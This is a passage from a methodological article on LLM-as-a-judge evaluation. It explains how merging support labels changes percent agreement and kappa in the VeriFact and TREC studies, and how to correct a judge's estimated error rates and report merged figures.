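| Human-written, simple claims | 64.9% | 79.0% | 79.2% |
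| Human-written, sentences | 66.8% | 77.9% | 78.5% |

The identity applies only when the verdicts stay the same, so the gain from merging is the difference between the first two columns, which is 11.1 points on human-written sentences. The remaining 0.6 points come from switching to other settings. On these sentences, the judge did best with 50 retrieved statements with three labels, but with 10 or 25 with two. The differences are small enough to be chance, but a team that tunes its system on one set of labels may not get the best system for the other.

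Merging the negative labels raises agreement only on claims that both the judge and the clinicians rejected. They both rejected about 26% of simple claims from human-written text, and chose different negative labels for more than half of those. According to the published figures, they both rejected fewer than 3% of simple claims from model-written text, so merging could not have added more than three points there. Across all the settings that Chung and colleagues tried, merging added about 11 to 18 points on human-written text and at most 1.4 points on model-written text.

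A program that always answers "Supported" gains nothing from merging, because it never uses a negative label. On human-written simple claims it scores roughly 64% both before and after merging, which is about the same as the judge's score before merging but some 15 points below it afterwards. The merged figure is more informative here because it includes cases where the judge correctly rejected an unsupported claim but gave the wrong reason.

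Comparisons that mix two-label and three-label figures can mislead. Chung and colleagues warn that the judge may do worse once doctors edit a model's draft, and estimate that agreement on simple claims "would drop from 88.8% towards 79.2%". But the first figure is for three labels and the second is for two. The drop is ten points with two labels throughout (89.3% to 79.2%) and 24 points with three (88.8% to 64.9%).

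The clinicians' agreement with one another would also rise. Nobody chose Supported for 2,455 of the 13,290 claims in the preprint. By a rough estimate from the published percentages, the clinicians agreed unanimously on one negative label for about half of these and split between the two negative labels on the other 1,200 or so. Merging would make those 1,200 unanimous, which adds two matching pairs of clinicians per claim. It would also add one matching pair for each of the 478 claims on which all three had chosen differently:

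(2 × 1,200 + 478) / (3 × 13,290) = 7%

The clinicians' average agreement would therefore rise from about 76.5% to about 84%. Comparing the judge's merged 79.2% with the clinicians' unmerged 73.3% on the same kind of text favors the judge, because merging the labels would raise the clinicians' agreement too.

### Kappa can go either way

Merging also raises the agreement expected by chance, so chance-corrected measures can fall. The TREC labels show both outcomes. The figures in the table are calculated from the counts that Thakur and colleagues published for the pairs that assessors labelled from scratch.

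| Labels merged | Percent agreement | Always choosing the most common label | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 41% | 0.33 |
| Partial Support with No Support | 74% | 59% | 0.47 |
| Full Support with Partial Support | 75% | 65% | 0.37 |
| Full Support with No Support | 63% | 75% | 0.15 |

The last row merges Full Support with No Support, which makes no sense, yet percent agreement still rises. Kappa falls by more than half, and GPT-4o does worse than a program that never chooses Partial Support.

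The two sensible ways to merge the labels give almost the same percent agreement, but GPT-4o's leniency raises the support rate more when partial support counts as supported. If only Full Support counts, the assessors accept 41% of pairs and GPT-4o accepts 46%, a difference of five points. If partial support counts too, the assessors accept 65% and GPT-4o accepts 82%, a difference of 17 points.

Warrens (2010), in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, gives the condition for kappa to rise, adapted from a 1986 result by Schouten. Let D be the share of claims on which the raters disagree and E the share expected by chance, so that kappa is 1 − D/E. Let d and e be the parts of D and E that involve the two labels to be merged. Merging removes d from D and e from E, so kappa rises if:

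d / e > D / E

In words, kappa rises if the raters confuse these two labels more often, relative to chance, than they confuse labels in general. In the TREC data, D/E is 44.0 / 66.1, or 0.67. The ratios for the three pairs are:

- Partial and No Support: 17.9 / 16.9 = 1.06, so kappa rises clearly.
- Full and Partial Support: 18.7 / 26.0 = 0.72, so kappa rises slightly.
- Full and No Support: 7.4 / 23.3 = 0.32, so kappa falls.

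D/E is an average of the ratios for the separate pairs, weighted by e. Unless all the ratios are equal, at least one is above the average and at least one is below it. With three or more labels, some merger then raises kappa and another lowers it, which is the theorem in the paper's title. Warrens requires only that two of the off-diagonal cells be nonzero and different, which isn't quite enough, because if two raters label independently, every ratio is 1 and kappa stays at zero whatever is merged.

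The paper's example is a table from Cohen's original article, in which 200 pairs of parents each chose one of three personality descriptions for their oldest child. Kappa is 0.49 with all three descriptions, and 0.31, 0.52 or 0.56 after two are merged, depending on which two. Repeated merging can change kappa more. In a table of the occupational status of 3,500 British fathers and sons, one series of mergers raises kappa from 0.18 to 0.41, and another lowers it to −0.28.

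The overall kappa for several labels is a weighted average of the kappas obtained by merging the labels into two (Warrens, 2011, *Cohen's Kappa is a Weighted Average*). For TREC, the 0.33 is a weighted average of 0.47, 0.37 and 0.15, where the 0.15 comes from the unwanted merger of the two end labels. The linearly weighted kappa for ordered labels averages only the mergers of adjacent labels (Warrens, 2011, *Cohen's Linearly Weighted Kappa is a Weighted Average of 2×2 Kappas*). For TREC, these have kappas of 0.47 and 0.37, and their weighted average is 0.43.

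Merging can also lower Gwet's AC1. With one of VeriFact's weakest settings, which retrieved five statements from the latest hospital stay, merging raised percent agreement on model-written sentences from 63.7% to 64.9% but lowered AC1 from 0.57 to 0.48. The formula for AC1 divides its chance term by the number of labels minus one, so removing a third label that raters hardly use roughly doubles that term, here from about 0.16 to 0.33. On human-written simple claims, where both negative labels are common, AC1 rose from 0.53 to 0.61 with the best settings.

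### A rise from 45% to 85%

Merging labels raised agreement much more in a study of a different labelling task. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examined what 14 language models do when a user disputes their answer. The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, and one set of labels recorded whether the model being judged maintained its claim, modified it, abandoned it or replaced it with another. Two people labelled the same 100 responses, and on those where they agreed, the judge matched them 44.9% of the time. Merging "maintained" with "modified", and "abandoned" with "replaced", raised this to 85.2%.

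The set of responses seems to have changed when the labels were merged, so the gain is not simply the share of responses on which the judge confused the merged labels. With four labels, the two people agreed on 69 responses, and 31 of 69 is 44.9%. No whole number out of 69 gives 85.2%, so the second figure probably covers a larger set that includes responses on which the people agreed only after the labels were merged.

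The 44.9% is also surprisingly low, because responses on which two people agree should be easier than average, and the judge matched one person's labels on 70.9% of all 320 responses that person had labelled. The kappas on the full samples are more reliable. Merging raised kappa from 0.52 to 0.67 between the judge and the first annotator, and from 0.54 to 0.67 between the two people. These results fit well with Alnasser and colleagues' conclusion that the difficulty lies in judging how far a model revised its claim, which is about as hard for people as for the judge.

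### Merging afterwards or asking for two labels

The VeriFact judge always chose among three labels, and Chung and colleagues merged its verdicts afterwards. The judge could give different verdicts if asked only whether the record supports a claim. GPT-4o chose Partial Support for 36% of the TREC pairs. Merging gives all of these pairs the same label, but a judge or human annotator with only two labels would have to decide each pair separately, and might accept a sentence with one small unsupported detail.

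None of the three studies also asked the two-label question, so their merged figures don't show how a judge would perform with a two-label prompt. Removing a distinction that raters find difficult could help them concentrate on whether support is complete. It could also make them less careful, since having to choose between "partly supported" and "fully supported" may lead them to check the details more closely.

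Researchers could test this for the judge with existing data. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* includes the exact statements that each judge received for each claim, so researchers could rerun the same model on the same evidence with a two-label prompt. To test people as well, they would have to randomly assign annotators to use either two labels or three.

The order of merging and voting can also change the final label. If two of three clinicians chose the same label, the merged majority is the same in either order. But if they chose Supported, Not Supported and Not Addressed, voting first gives no majority, while merging first gives a two-to-one majority for the negative label. In VeriFact, the order affects at most the 478 three-way splits, which adjudicating clinicians could still label Supported. Anyone with access to the released labels can compare the two methods.

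### What the merged label hides

After merging, a user can't tell from the label whether a claim conflicts with the source or is absent from it. A doctor would respond differently to each, as described in "Choosing the labels and defining the negative ones". The merged score also no longer penalizes a judge for labeling an absent claim as a conflict. VeriFact's judge would often do this on human-written text, and the doctor would then look for conflicts that don't exist.

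Merging the labels can also hide a change for the worse. Suppose 20% of the claims in an old system's summaries are unsupported, nearly all because the record doesn't mention them. If 20% of a new system's claims are also unsupported, but half of those contradict the record, both systems get the same two-label score.

The finer labels can still contain information when agreement on two labels is good. In the TREC data, GPT-4o and the assessors both withheld Full Support from 43.5% of pairs. On these pairs, they agreed 59% of the time on whether support was partial or absent, with a kappa of about 0.24, which is weak but better than chance. Warrens cautions against merging labels on statistical grounds alone, since the merged labels may be more reliable but make less sense. If merging two labels raises kappa, raters may be confusing them, and clearer definitions might be a better remedy.

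Software can still display the finer labels and merge them only for scoring. It can also show the judge's explanations, as VeriFact does. For the cardiomyopathy claim, the explanation was right although the label was wrong.

### Correcting an estimated rate

Two labels are enough to decide whether a text needs revision, and to estimate how many of its claims lack support. A judge's raw rate is usually biased, but researchers can correct it if they know the judge's sensitivity for unsupported claims (Se) and its specificity (Sp, the share of supported claims that it accepts). If π is the true share of unsupported claims, the share p that the judge flags is:

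p = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction by solving this for π:

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. In the invented table of 100 claims, the judge flagged 16 of 20 unsupported claims and accepted 74 of 80 supported ones, so its sensitivity (Se) is 0.80 and its specificity (Sp) is 0.925. In a text where half of the claims lack support, this judge would flag 43.75% of them all. The corrected rate is (0.4375 + 0.925 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.925 − 1), or 50%, which matches the true rate.

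The TREC data allow a rougher test on real labels. Counting only No Support as unsupported, GPT-4o had a sensitivity of 0.395 and a specificity of 0.935 on the 22 topics that assessors labelled from scratch. On the other 14 topics, it chose No Support for 19% of pairs. The correction doubles this:

(0.190 + 0.935 − 1) / (0.395 + 0.935 − 1) = 38%

The assessors chose No Support for 31% of these pairs. The corrected figure is seven points above that, and the raw figure is 12 points below it. But the assessors could see GPT-4o's labels on these topics, which may have led them to choose No Support less often, so the correction may be more accurate than this comparison suggests.

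*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is small. In the TREC example the denominator is 0.33, so a one-point error in the share of flagged pairs becomes a three-point error in the corrected rate.

When unsupported claims are rare, specificity matters most. Suppose a judge flags 10% of claims and has a sensitivity of 0.60. If its specificity is 0.95, the corrected rate of unsupported claims is 9%. The corrected rate would be 6% with a specificity of 0.93 and 12% with 0.97. Researchers would need human labels for roughly 450 supported claims to estimate specificity to within two percentage points, or more if the claims come from only a few documents.

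*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a judge that decided whether two points from reviews of the same scientific paper were similar. The judge identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, for a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. If a judge with these rates flagged 5% of pairs as similar, the corrected rate would be about 2%. If it flagged fewer than 3.2%, the formula would give a negative rate, which the researchers replaced with zero. To calculate confidence intervals, they resampled whole papers and varied the sensitivity and specificity, so the intervals include the uncertainty in the human check. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula for such intervals and a way to narrow them by choosing which claims people should label.

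No correction is possible if the judge flags nothing, because the formula then gives zero or less, whatever the sensitivity. This happened in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle customer transactions, where a judge reported no defects in a batch in which human reviewers confirmed 23. According to the same study, the error rates and the flagged share must also use the same unit. With VeriFact's units, for example, a sensitivity measured on whole sentences can't correct a rate measured on simple claims.

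The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the new text as on the text that people labelled. That is doubtful for a judge like VeriFact's, which rejects many supported claims when its search returns too little evidence. Changing the search settings or the kind of text would require new human labels. The corrected rate estimates what the annotators would have found, including any mistakes they tend to make.

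If people have labelled a random sample of the same text, another method, called PPI++, starts from their rate and uses the judge only to adjust it:

π = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the full text − judge's rate in the sample)

The researchers choose the λ that makes the estimate most precise, and a λ of zero ignores the judge. This approach avoids dividing by a small number. However, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that the Rogan–Gladen correction can in principle reuse one set of human labels for several models, provided the judge errs at the same rate on all of them.

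### Reporting a merged figure

A study that merges labels should report agreement for the same verdicts before and after merging, and should merge the human annotators' labels in the same way as the judge's. For VeriFact's human-written simple claims, a full report could read: "The judge matched the reference on 64.9% of claims with three labels, and the same verdicts matched on 79.0% when Not Supported and Not Addressed were counted as one label. Always answering Supported would match on roughly 64% in both cases."

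The report should also state which labels were merged, whether they were merged before or after the vote, and whether the judge saw the original labels or only two. Counting partial support as support makes a large difference in TREC.

Readers also need to know whether the researchers chose the merging rule before they saw the results. Three labels can be reduced to two in three ways, and four labels in seven. In the TREC data, kappa ranges from 0.15 to 0.47 depending on the merger, so a researcher who tries every merger and reports the best one will overstate how well the judge does. A merger chosen afterwards can still be reasonable if the researchers disclose this and publish the full cross-table, which lets readers calculate kappa for the other mergers.
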